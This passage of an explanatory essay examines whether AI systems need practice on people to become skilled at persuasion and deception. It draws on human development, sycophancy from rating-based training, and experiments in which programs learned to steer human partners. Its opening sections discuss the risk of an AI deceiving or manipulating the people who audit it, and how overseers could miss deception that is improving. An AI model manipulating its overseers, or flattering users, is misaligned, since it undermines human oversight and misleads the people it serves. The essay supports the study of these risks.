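# Does skill at persuasion and deception require practice on people? Evidence from human development and from AI systems

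## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue a case, flatter a user or keep up a false story. Some accounts of how AI could end in catastrophe depend on a system that does these things well enough to get its way with people. A common objection is that people learn to persuade and deceive through years of practice on other people who react. On this view, a model that learned from text has had no such practice, so it should stay bad at handling people however much else it knows.

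A saleswoman who has had ten thousand sales conversations has learned from customers' reactions. She once named the price too early, saw the customer lose interest, and stopped doing it. She also dropped the jokes that fell flat. A language model that has never sold anything may have been trained on sales manuals, call transcripts and novels about salesmen, which together contain more about selling than she could read in a lifetime. But it hasn't had a person respond to each thing it tried, or the chance to do it differently next time. The question is whether a persuader needs that kind of practice, or whether it is just how people happen to acquire the skill.

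### Why the answer matters

If the skill requires practice on people, a dangerous system would have to go through a clumsy period. It would need access to many people, many of its attempts would fail, and somebody would complain or notice something odd in the logs. This would take time, and developers could watch for it. If the skill instead comes with general ability, through reading and reasoning, a system would not have to go through this period, and the first one able to manipulate its supervisors might be one that nobody had ever seen try.

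The difference matters in practice to safety researchers. The essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes a "lab mice problem": researchers would like to study deceptive systems while those systems are still weak, but when the essay was written, few systems seemed to deceive their supervisors at all. If practice is necessary, weak deceivers should appear before strong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, gives some reason not to rely on this. It finds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. These findings concern AI in general and do not establish whether persuasion follows the same pattern.

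The people at risk could be very few or very many. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the narrow case, in which an AI with its own aims sways the people whose job is to audit it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a broad one, in which machines hold most of a society's persuasive power and people's beliefs may shift towards whatever suits the machines or the small group running them.

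Even if practice turns out to be necessary, that is only limited reassurance, because overseers might not recognize it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* points out that if overseers catch fewer deceptions, the system could have become either more honest or better at deceiving. Practice would therefore be easiest to spot at the start and harder to spot as it succeeded. It could also happen openly, as part of product improvement. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and if developers train their models on how those people react, the models are practicing on them.

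### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Persuasion* here means using communication, whether fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does. For example, a doctor might persuade a smoker to quit by showing him how the lungs recover afterward.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, often covertly. For example, a fundraiser might learn that a donor is lonely, call her in the evenings, and let her feel that the calls will stop if the donations do. Everything the fundraiser says may be true, but the fundraiser is getting donations by exploiting her loneliness when he should be giving her reasons to donate.

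*Deception* is causing someone to hold a false belief because it serves the deceiver's ends. A man selling a car that has been in a crash might tell the buyer it has never had a scratch. He could also mislead the buyer with a true statement, such as "I drive it to work every day and it has never let me down", if he works at the end of his street and the drive barely tests the car. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise counts true statements and strategic omissions among the means of deception.

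Some cases are harder to classify, such as a charity printing a photograph of one hungry child, with her name, above a donation form. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence that works through feeling rather than the merits of an argument, which puts the photograph close to manipulation. But the child is real, the purpose of the appeal is plain, and pity seems a sensible response. Whether the appeal is manipulative depends on whether the photograph informs the donor's judgement or bypasses it, and two people who agree on all the facts can disagree about that.

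Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and manipulation as a subset of persuasion. The definitions above do the same. Coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which rearranges how the options appear, fall outside this scheme. Other writers treat persuasion and deception as separate categories. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the persuader supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, while the deceiver corrupts the facts the target reasons from. According to the paper, deception also requires knowing what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. The distinction matters to the main question because practice might be necessary for one of these skills but not another.

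It is unclear whether a model can have "ends" at all. Deception among people also usually draws on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others, including false beliefs, and it is disputed whether language models have this ability. *AI Deception* (2025) avoids these questions with a functional test. A system deceives if its signal leads someone to a false belief, the person acts on that belief, and the action benefits the system. A chatbot that invents a reference by mistake, with nothing to gain, does not meet this test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* adopts a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which a persuader operates as though its claim were true and a deceiver does not. By this definition, a negotiating program is deceiving if it announces a rival bidder but sets its own prices as if there were none. Persuasion can also occur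 without intent. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and *Artificial Influence* counts this as persuasion although Google never meant the system to convince him.

### Body, feedback and experiment

The saleswoman's conversations gave her several things that people often treat as one when they argue about AI. She has a body, and met her customers through face, voice, gesture and touch. She had *interactive feedback*, meaning that she acted on a person, observed the reaction and changed her later behaviour accordingly. She may also have experimented, deliberately varying what she did to find out what works.

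Text chat gives feedback without physical presence. A film has faces and voices but gives no feedback, because the characters do the same things whatever the viewer does. Learning from a film, or from any record of what others did, is *passive learning*.

Getting feedback is also different from experimenting. A waiter who greets every table with the same words sees hundreds of reactions but learns nothing about how people would react to a different greeting. A seller who offers discounts only to customers who are already leaving will see that discounts go with lost sales, and may conclude that discounts put people off. To learn what a discount does, she would have to offer it to some customers and not others, regardless of how interested they seem.

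| Situation | Faces, voices or presence | Feedback to the learner | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling in person, one fixed pitch | yes | yes | no |
| Selling in person, pitches varied on purpose | yes | yes | yes |
| Chatting by text | no | yes | only if the learner varies its approach |
| Watching a film | yes, as a spectator | no | no |
| Reading transcripts of sales calls | no | no | no |
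| Reading the results of a trial of two pitches | no | no | yes, by someone else |

The last row matters for language models because published text contains the results of many experiments on people. A model can also get feedback without a person by practising on a *simulated user*, a second model that plays the part of a person.

A body might matter while someone is learning to persuade, or only later, while persuading. *Artificial Influence* lists the lack of a body among AI's handicaps on the grounds that body language and speech patterns affect whom people trust. That reason concerns performance and does not show that a learner needs a body to acquire the skill. Conversely, someone who learned face to face may later persuade entirely by letter.

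### How developers make a language model

Training begins with *pre-training*, in which developers have the model predict each next word in an enormous body of existing text. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the right word likelier. This is learning from *static text*, a fixed body of writing that the learner did not produce and cannot influence. The text includes records of people reacting to each other, such as a forum user replying to an argument that she had not thought of it that way, but nobody in it is reacting to the model.

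*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as a broad set of ideal responses, some by human writers and some by existing models. At this step the model learns from the writers' sense of a good answer, mostly without reactions to its own attempts.

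They enter at the next step, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, something scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics or code the score can come from checking the answer, with no human opinion involved. For conversation it often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people will rate or react to a response. Developers show people two responses, A and B, record which they prefer, and fit the reward model's scores *r* to the choices:

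P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose either response. If A's score is one point higher, A is expected to be chosen about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices, it can score millions of new responses without more human ratings.

The people who make those choices may only read conversations, or they may talk with the model themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes both arrangements at Meta. Some annotators judged the final reply in a finished conversation, while others chatted with the model live and judged it turn by turn.

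After deployment, developers can also train on users' reactions. Nie and colleagues at Meta built characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and developed them over 15 generations of models. Once the product was public, they repeated the same cycle. They released a model, collected conversations, trained reward models, trained the next chat model, and compared it with the old one on randomly chosen users before the next release. Their main reward came from annotators' preferences because user behaviour was noisy, but they also used thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes to help select training examples. OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. It began to withdraw the update three days after release because the model had become sycophantic,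 meaning that it flattered and agreed too readily.

Today's deployed models are therefore products of more than static text, but they don't learn from one customer to the next as the saleswoman does. A deployed model can adapt to what a user has written so far, but its weights normally stay the same until developers retrain it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for learning from real users' conversations, but its experiments used a fixed dataset and it leaves a continually updated model to future work. User reactions are also mostly the wrong kind of data for learning persuasion, because a thumbs-up shows that the user was pleased but doesn't show whether she changed her mind. Developers can train directly on changes of mind, and one research team has done so, but it is hard to tell from outside how much companies do anything similar. The *International AI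 Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed as limited.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the numbers in this field come from one experimental design. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 version, participants rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns them a conversation partner, human or AI, who tries to persuade them by text. Participants then rate the stance again. A control group has a similar chat about a neutral, non-political topic.

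The result is a *percentage-point effect*, the shift in average agreement compared with the control group. If both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuaded group ends at 52 and the control group at 43, the effect is 9 points. The persuaded group's other 3 points would have occurred without the conversation, perhaps because people answer a question differently the second time. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because it leaves the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation.

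An effect of 9 points is an average. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way. It doesn't show how many people changed their minds, so Hackenburg and colleagues report separately how many initial opponents ended up as supporters. Relative figures can also mislead, because a rise from 8 points to 12 can be described as a gain of 4 percentage points or of 50%.

Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that leaned to one side, so their comparison measures the effect of a conversation with the model relative to slanted reading. They report odds ratios instead of points. For example, if 30 people in 100 switch sides after talking to the model and 20 in 100 after reading the cards, the odds are 30 to 70 against 20 to 80, a ratio of about 1.7. Converting that ratio into a shift on the 0 to 100 scale requires the underlying ratings. They also measured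 behaviour as well as opinion, such as whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of their bonus.

None of these scales measures how the change came about. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because fair and manipulative arguments can both change it. To find manipulation, they had to separately count eight kinds of cue in the model's messages, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Finding falsehoods takes another check. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims that their models had made. Even a false claim counts as deception only if it also served the persuader's ends.

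## The view that influence must be practised on people

In a 2026 online forum post, NicholasKees raised the objection that current AI systems get almost no practice in dealing directly with people. They learn about people from text, and from reward models and environments that developers derive from human data. NicholasKees argued that this could teach a system to predict what people will do, believe or want, but not how to intervene among them, and therefore leans towards thinking that even very advanced systems will have fairly poor social skills.

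The post gives two reasons, one about cause and effect and one about the price of good data. Other writers add that people can't put much of their social skill into words. Rebutting one of these three reasons may not rebut the others.

### Predicting people and changing what they do

Suppose a seller has 200 customers, half reluctant and half keen. She offers a discount mostly to the reluctant ones, since the keen ones will probably buy anyway.

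| Customers | Got the offer | Of these, bought | Got no offer | Of these, bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 90 | 27 (30%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Keen | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 36 (36%) | 100 | 73 (73%) |

The discount raised sales by 20 points among reluctant customers and by 10 points among keen ones, assuming that within each group she chose more or less at random whom to offer it to. The totals in the bottom row make it look as if discounts drive people away, because most of the people who got the discount were unlikely to buy in the first place. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

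The 36% is still a correct prediction. A bystander who watched her make an offer, knowing nothing about the customer, would be right to put the chance of a sale at 36%. But the seller wants to know what would happen if she made the offer to everyone, and statisticians mark that question with a *do*:

P(sale | offer) = 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%

P(sale | do(offer)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%

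The bystander's figure weights the two groups 90 to 10, their proportions among people who got the offer, while the seller's figure weights them equally, as they occur among all her customers. The same calculation shows that she would sell to 45% of customers if she never offered the discount, so the discount raises the share who buy by 15 percentage points overall.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict conversations that other people steered, as a bystander might. According to the causal argument, a persuader who wants to influence someone on purpose has to know what her own move would cause. The people in the training text chose their moves for reasons, and some of those reasons, such as a customer's folded arms or a remark from last week, also affected the outcome but were not recorded in the text. What follows a move in the text can therefore differ from what the move causes, and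 more text from the same people makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues more broadly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In a conversation, the two are nearly the same, since what happens next is mostly that the other person says something. The causal argument depends only on the narrower point that a customer may reply differently to a seller who had reasons for what she said than to a model that copies her.

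A related problem appears once a model starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records that leave out what the expert knew. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. But in the records the opened box always held the prize, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and predicts a prize with certainty when the real chance is one half. A sales model could make the same mistake after training on transcripts of a salesman who presses for a signature only when he can see that the customer is ready. It would press at an arbitrary moment and then carry on as if the customer were ready.

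Ortega and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary confounding, which affects the discount figures, though both involve a hidden factor. They also simulated an expert playing five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. In two of the three runs they print, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a worse machine. When it learned only from the results of those choices, it found the best machine in all three. They argue that a larger set of records would not help, even if it contained every possible sequence of moves. Seeing what the expert saw does help. If the discount records had shown which customers were keen and which were reluctant, a reader could have done the calculation above without meeting any of them.

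Failing that, the learner can act and see what happens. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that programs imitating an expert in standard control tasks and realistic driving settings can do worse when they have more information, because they mistake which features of the situation cause the expert's actions. Their remedy is for the program either to interact with its environment or to query the expert. Practice is therefore only one of the remedies, since querying an expert isn't practice on customers.

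Evidence from political advertising is the best reply to the suggestion that a model could also learn from reading about other people's experiments. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. It examines whether features that scholars or campaign staff believe in, such as a negative tone, new facts about the candidate or an appeal to anger, predict which advertisements work. None did so reliably, and features associated with stronger effects in the 2018 races below presidential level no longer were in 2020. A persuader who had read everything about past campaigns would apparently still have to test the next advertisement.

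The same result is a problem for relying on experience. The rules that campaign professionals had drawn from their long experience didn't reliably predict effects either. Randomized comparisons did better, and someone can spend a whole career selling or campaigning without making one. So the causal argument supports experiments on people more than it supports ordinary practice, and it gives no reason to think that the experimenter needs a body.

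### What people know but can't write down

A good negotiator may know when to wait before naming a figure but be unable to explain how she knows. Knowledge that people use but can't state is *tacit*. If social skill consists largely of tacit knowledge, and text contains only what people could put into words, then a model that learns from text will miss most of the skill. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about organizations in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so they expect AI developers to need a separate round of trial and feedback in each sector.

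Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, apply the idea to words. A toddler tries out "You're so lame!" on people and learns from the results what the word does. "Don't be a fool!" may sound playful to one person and hurt another who once struggled at school. They argue that a speaker must take part in activities such as negotiating or comforting someone to learn what language does to people, and that a fixed body of text does not allow the necessary experiments.

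The weak step is the one from "she can't explain it" to "the text leaves it out". A transcript doesn't contain the negotiator's theory of what she does, but it does contain what she said and when in the conversation she said it. A model that learns to predict her next line can pick up the pattern whether or not she could describe it, much as children learn grammar from parents who couldn't state the rules. What the transcript loses is whatever never passed through words, such as her tone or the other side's glance at the clock. The argument is therefore strong for skill in a room and much weaker for text chat, where the transcript holds nearly everything that either side could see of the other. (Whether someone can master the talk of a trade without doing the work is an older dispute between Hubert Dreyfus and Harry Collins, whose position *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes.)

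### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use a thought experiment to illustrate what a learner misses if it has only words. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable. It is good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

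Bender and Koller accept that the octopus could probably manage small talk, because such talk mainly serves a social purpose and needn't be about anything. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who begs for help making a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus can't give any.

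Bender and Koller's conclusion is about meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. These intents are about things outside language. A learner that has seen only expressions lacks the intents, and they argue that no amount of further text can supply them. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Better answers from later models don't show that those models have learned meaning, because Bender and Koller accept that a system without it could score well on tests that don't demand perfection.

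In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus's social skill holds up, and it fails because it knows nothing about coconuts and sticks. They don't claim that it would be bad with people. It even meets the functional test for deception in *AI Deception*, because A believes she is talking to B and keeps talking, which gives the lonely octopus the company it wanted. It learned to do this entirely by eavesdropping. Bender and Koller give much of the credit to A, who expects messages to mean something and supplies the meaning herself. This is a good reason to doubt that the octopus understands her, but not that it influences her, since con artists also rely on victims to fill in the gaps.

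The thought experiment is more relevant to long deceptions. Bender and Koller expect the octopus's messages to drift from those of someone who means what they say, so a lie that depended on the facts of A's island would eventually fail. They also think it is hopeless to infer people's intents from words without a way to make and test guesses, which comes close to requiring interactive feedback. But their argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text. They allow that a learner could get some of what is missing from records of conversations labelled by whether they succeeded. Developers give chat models something like this when they post-train them on human ratings. Some ordinary text has such labels too. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider it.

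### What practice would cost

NicholasKees sees two ways developers could in principle supply the practice: hiring a great many people, or finding a cheaper stand-in, such as other AI systems playing the people. NicholasKees guesses that good data on persuasion would be extremely expensive and that no especially good stand-in will turn up.

Practice on people takes a lot of resources, partly because most attempts at persuasion have small effects and people vary a great deal, so it takes many people to show which of two pitches works better. If about half say yes either way, a standard trial needs roughly 3.92 / d² people for each pitch, where d is the difference between the pitches as a proportion. (This accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing one that is.) That is about 390 people per pitch for a difference of 10 points, and about 39,000 for a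 difference of 1 point. Comparing political advertisements takes especially large trials. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.8 points, with a standard deviation between advertisements of only 0.3. Asking people for their views beforehand reduces the number needed, but practice on people will always take more resources than practice at chess.

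The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly compares the game-playing program AlphaZero, which needed only a few hours of play against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because safety limited how fast each round of testing could grow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to advance more slowly wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, because of the harm they could do to society, and they think it should. In one such experiment, researchers secretly had AI-run accounts argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, and Reddit threatened legal action, according to Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment*. This case is weak evidence about what a company could do with its own users.

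The cost argument is weakest for companies that already run popular chatbots. They have the conversations, and Meta's developers were already comparing versions of their chat models on randomly chosen users. Some users even say at the start of a chat that they're open to changing their minds, and at the end that they have. Such chats are probably a small share of the total, but with hundreds of millions of users they could still provide a lot of data. Even where costs are high, they can only delay a developer who is willing to pay them.

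### What to expect if the view is right

If the view is right, models should describe people well and influence them badly. A model might correctly predict that a lapsed donor will ignore the next letter, and explain why, but be unable to write a letter that brings her back. This gap should persist as models improve at other things, because more reading shouldn't close it. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) describes a weakness of this kind. Dialogue models typically responded to what a person had said without accounting for how their reply would influence her, which limited them in negotiation and persuasion. More recent results are evidence against the view. For example, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans.

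NicholasKees acknowledges two ways the view could be wrong. General intelligence might bring social skill without much practice, or a system might persuade extremely well without much social skill, for example by knowing more than the other person. In the second case, a model could win arguments about tax policy and still fail to notice that someone was humouring it. But if defenders of the view attribute every success to superior knowledge and only the failures to social skill, the view no longer predicts anything about persuasion. A fair test would use tasks where facts help little, such as calming an angry customer, or would hold constant how much information each persuader supplies.

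Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve. If so, practice wouldn't take a model much further either. This prediction is easy to confuse with the view that influence must be practised on people, but it could come true even if practice were unnecessary.

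The view also implies large gains once a model gets practice. Almost everyone would expect some gain, but on this view training on real people's reactions should improve a model's influence more than the same effort spent on extra text or a larger model. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. This does not directly support the view, because they built their training environments from existing records of people persuading each other, the kind of stand-in that NicholasKees doubted, and the models improved without practising on anyone. Only a trial with live people would show whether the improvement carries over to them. Cheng and You also found that the most advanced models persuaded well in these environments without the extra training, which someone who holds the view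 would not expect.

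## The view that records of human behaviour are enough

The opposite view is that a system can learn to influence people from records of what other people did. Someone who holds this view can accept that a persuader must know what effects her own actions would have, but denies that she must learn this by practising on people herself.

On this view, text records many experiments on people and their results, and a system that predicts such text well has to infer what the people in it want and believe. If the system has also learned how people probe one another, it can experiment during the conversation in which it needs the answer.

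### Other people's experiments

Some records avoid the problem of unrecorded reasons, which makes transcripts misleading. If a charity sends one letter to a random half of its mailing list and another to the rest, then publishes what each half gave, a reader can learn which letter worked better without sending either.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a passive learner's data may come from someone who acted. Someone who only reads a scientific paper still gets the results of its interventions, and Lampinen and colleagues argue that the same is true of a language model learning from internet text. This is partly an answer to Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can't get beyond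 associations, however sophisticated it is.

Few records of persuasion are proper trials. A negotiation transcript shows an offer and the reply to it, and a thread on r/ChangeMyView shows which argument a user credited with changing their view, but in both cases somebody chose the move for a reason rather than at random. Unlike a transcript, a novel can show what a liar knows, what she tells her husband and what he makes of it, but the outcome is only what the novelist thought would happen.

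The record is also lopsided for deception, because a lie that nobody detected appears in it as an honest statement. The lies identified as such are mostly those that failed or that the liar later confessed. A system might therefore learn a lot about what gives liars away and less about what works.

### Predicting a person's next line

Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord, "I have been happy here and I'm sure we can settle this between us." Her next sentence depends on whether she wants to stay or is collecting evidence for court, so a model will predict it better if it can infer which.

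Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writing in these terms. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention on the basis of them, and produces words to carry it out. The model sees only the words. To predict what comes next, it has in effect to weigh up the kinds of writer who could have produced the text so far:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(next words | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far)

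The sum is over possible combinations of beliefs and desires. On Andreas's account, the model need not start with any particular beliefs of its own. The text so far narrows down what a hypothetical author believes and wants, and the continuation follows from those beliefs and desires.

The same reasoning applies to the landlord, because in a conversation the person who receives a message writes the next one. Predicting his reply means estimating what he thought of the letter, which is close to what a persuader would want to know before sending it.

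Predicting words does not necessarily require a model of people. Training favours such a model only so far as it improves prediction, and much correspondence is predictable from its stock phrases. How well a given system models people's minds has to be tested, for example with the theory-of-mind tests that psychologists devised for children. Even a system that predicts landlords' replies well may fail to predict what a particular landlord would do if the system itself sent the letter.

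### Learning to experiment by watching an expert

Lampinen and colleagues ask whether someone can learn to run successful new experiments by reading a textbook of past ones. They answer by splitting the task into two stages. The agent first intervenes on each variable in turn and sees what changes, then uses what it has found to reach a goal. The first stage can be a fixed routine, which is easy to copy from demonstrations. It gives the agent all the information it needs about the new situation, so in principle the agent could have learned the second stage from demonstrations too.

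They tested this in a small artificial world with five variables, A to E. A graph of arrows determines which variables affect which, and each episode uses a new graph. The agent gets five turns to experiment. On each turn it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees the values of all five before and after. It is then told which variable to maximise, and its reward is the value that variable reaches.

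The agent never acted during training and only learned to imitate recordings of an expert program that tried every variable, worked out the arrows and made the best move. The recordings covered 1,277 arrangements of arrows, and in none of them did D affect E, even indirectly. In the tests, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and in the harder version, setting D was the best move. The agent therefore had to discover and use a link that was in none of the recordings. Each variable had its own input and actions, and nothing in the agent's design indicated that D was the same sort of thing as A or B.

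The agent earned close to the best possible reward on both new and familiar arrangements. Simpler rules can also do fairly well, such as repeating whichever action produced the highest value or choosing the variable that correlates best with the target. Lampinen and colleagues found that the agent's moves matched the optimal strategy significantly more than they matched any of four such rules. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that set before.

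The result depends on the agent being able to act when it is tested, and on variety in the recordings. When the agent could only watch the variables change by themselves, it did much worse, though still better than when it couldn't watch at all. After learning from 428 arrangements of arrows, it still coped to some extent with new ones, but after learning from 195 it coped poorly.

### Explanations, and a test on a language model

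In a harder task, Lampinen and colleagues gave an agent scenes of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it was not told which feature. Before its final choice, it could experiment with a "magic wand", for instance by making one object a unique colour and picking it up to see whether a reward came.

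Agents learned this much better if they also had to predict short explanations during training, such as a note that shape was the feature that mattered. In some recordings, the rewarded object was unique in all three features, so watching could not show which one mattered. But agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

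Writing about people contains many such explanations. A negotiator may write in a memoir that the other side gave way because its loan was falling due, which no transcript of the meeting would show. But memoirs are often wrong about why somebody gave way. The agents followed whichever explanation they had learned to predict, so they would presumably have followed a false one just as readily.

The language model in the last test was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and had been trained only to predict text. The researchers put the wand game into words and gave the model four complete example games in its prompt. The feature that mattered in these examples was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to play a game in which the third feature, in this case texture, mattered. Examples alone weren't enough. The model succeeded when the examples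 included explanations or written-out reasoning, and did so most reliably when they included both.

The model had a good deal of help. For each condition, the researchers wrote ten candidate prompts and kept the one that worked best on games with the familiar features. The player in the examples also tested colour, shape and texture in the same order every time. When that player instead stopped as soon as it found the answer, as a sensible person would, the model's performance fell drastically in games where texture was the new feature. Texture came last in the order, so the examples no longer showed a player whose experiments failed twice.

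Lampinen and colleagues cite studies of people, animals and programs in which active learning was more effective than passive learning, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies. Their causal graphs were small and had no loops, whereas in a conversation each person's mood affects the other's.

The bigger problem for persuasion is that the expert tried everything, in an order unrelated to the answer, and the record included every result. Salespeople rarely work like that. The expert could also set a variable to −4 to see what happened, whereas people can get annoyed when someone experiments on them.

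### Influence learned from a cooking game

None of those experiments involved influencing a person. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) came closer, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players share a kitchen, where they carry onions or tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for points. They can't talk, so a player can influence the other only by where she stands and puts things.

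The researchers recorded 20 games between people playing normally. In 5 more, one player earned a small extra reward, which the other didn't know about, for moving ingredients to the counters. They trained a program on the recordings by *offline reinforcement learning*, which means learning from fixed records which actions lead to high scores, without playing. The program estimates how many points will follow from each action in each situation.

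These estimates let the program combine pieces of different games. In one game, a player might pick up a plate, realise she wants an onion, and drop the plate on the counter. In another, a player finds a plate beside her and uses it to serve the soup. Neither player was passing a plate to a partner, but a program that combines the two games can learn that leaving a plate near someone may get her to serve the soup.

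The test used new scoring rules. In one kitchen a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. The partners didn't know this, so the program had to steer them. The alternatives were programs trained by copying the recorded players, by copying only the ten best recordings, or by practising against other programs with no human data. Ten people took part, and the programs trained by each method played 30 games per kitchen. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, the program averaged 220 points in the delivery game, about 50% more than the best alternative, and 165 in the tomato game, about double the best alternative.

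In one of the delivery games, the program left a plate near its partner and went to get more ingredients, and the partner put down her onion and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found that nobody in them had passed a plate this way.

A second version of the program also estimated its partner's current strategy from her recent moves. When tomatoes were worth double, it stood between her and the onions, then went back to its own work once she seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. To check whether it was simply better at cooking, the researchers paired each program with a scripted partner that fetched onions whatever the program did. All the programs scored about the same with this partner, which suggests that the advantage came from changing what people did.

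This is good evidence that a program can learn to influence people it has never practised on, and nobody had demonstrated the plate trick, at least. The onion-blocking is less impressive as an original tactic, because for that experiment the researchers made new recordings in which only one player knew about the tomato bonus, so that this player would try to influence the other. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist who was not involved, told Science News he wished the researchers had better documented how the program changed people's behaviour.

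Leaving a plate within reach is also closer to a nudge than to persuasion, and the computer scientist Micah Carroll told Science News that blocking a partner's path could be seen as coercion. A kitchen with six possible actions is far simpler than a conversation.

### From the kitchen to conversation

The same three researchers, with Jessica Lin, moved on to conversation in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, where they trained models to ask for charitable donations and to give mental health support. Combining pieces of recordings wasn't enough here, because the recorded people seldom used a good strategy. The researchers therefore had a language model reread each finished conversation and propose better lines, reasoning that it is easier to see what one should have said after hearing the reply. Another model, fitted to the recordings, then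 wrote how the conversation might have continued.

The model trained on this enlarged collection greatly outperformed existing dialogue agents in a study with real users. This result only partly supports the view. No person reacted to the model during training, but the recordings alone were too poor and had to be supplemented with a model's predictions about people.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, applied offline reinforcement learning to a harder request, persuading reluctant residents to leave their homes before a wildfire arrives. Their program learned from recorded dialogues which of several operators' styles to use at each turn, and a language model wrote the words. With people playing the residents, the program succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations. A language model without access to the evacuation dialogues succeeded in 42 of 54, and one that looked up examples from them,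 but didn't learn when to use each style, succeeded in 35.

A difference of two conversations is far too small to credit to the training. The model's success with only its general training is more notable, although people playing a part may give in more easily because they have no house to lose.

### When a model takes its own words as evidence

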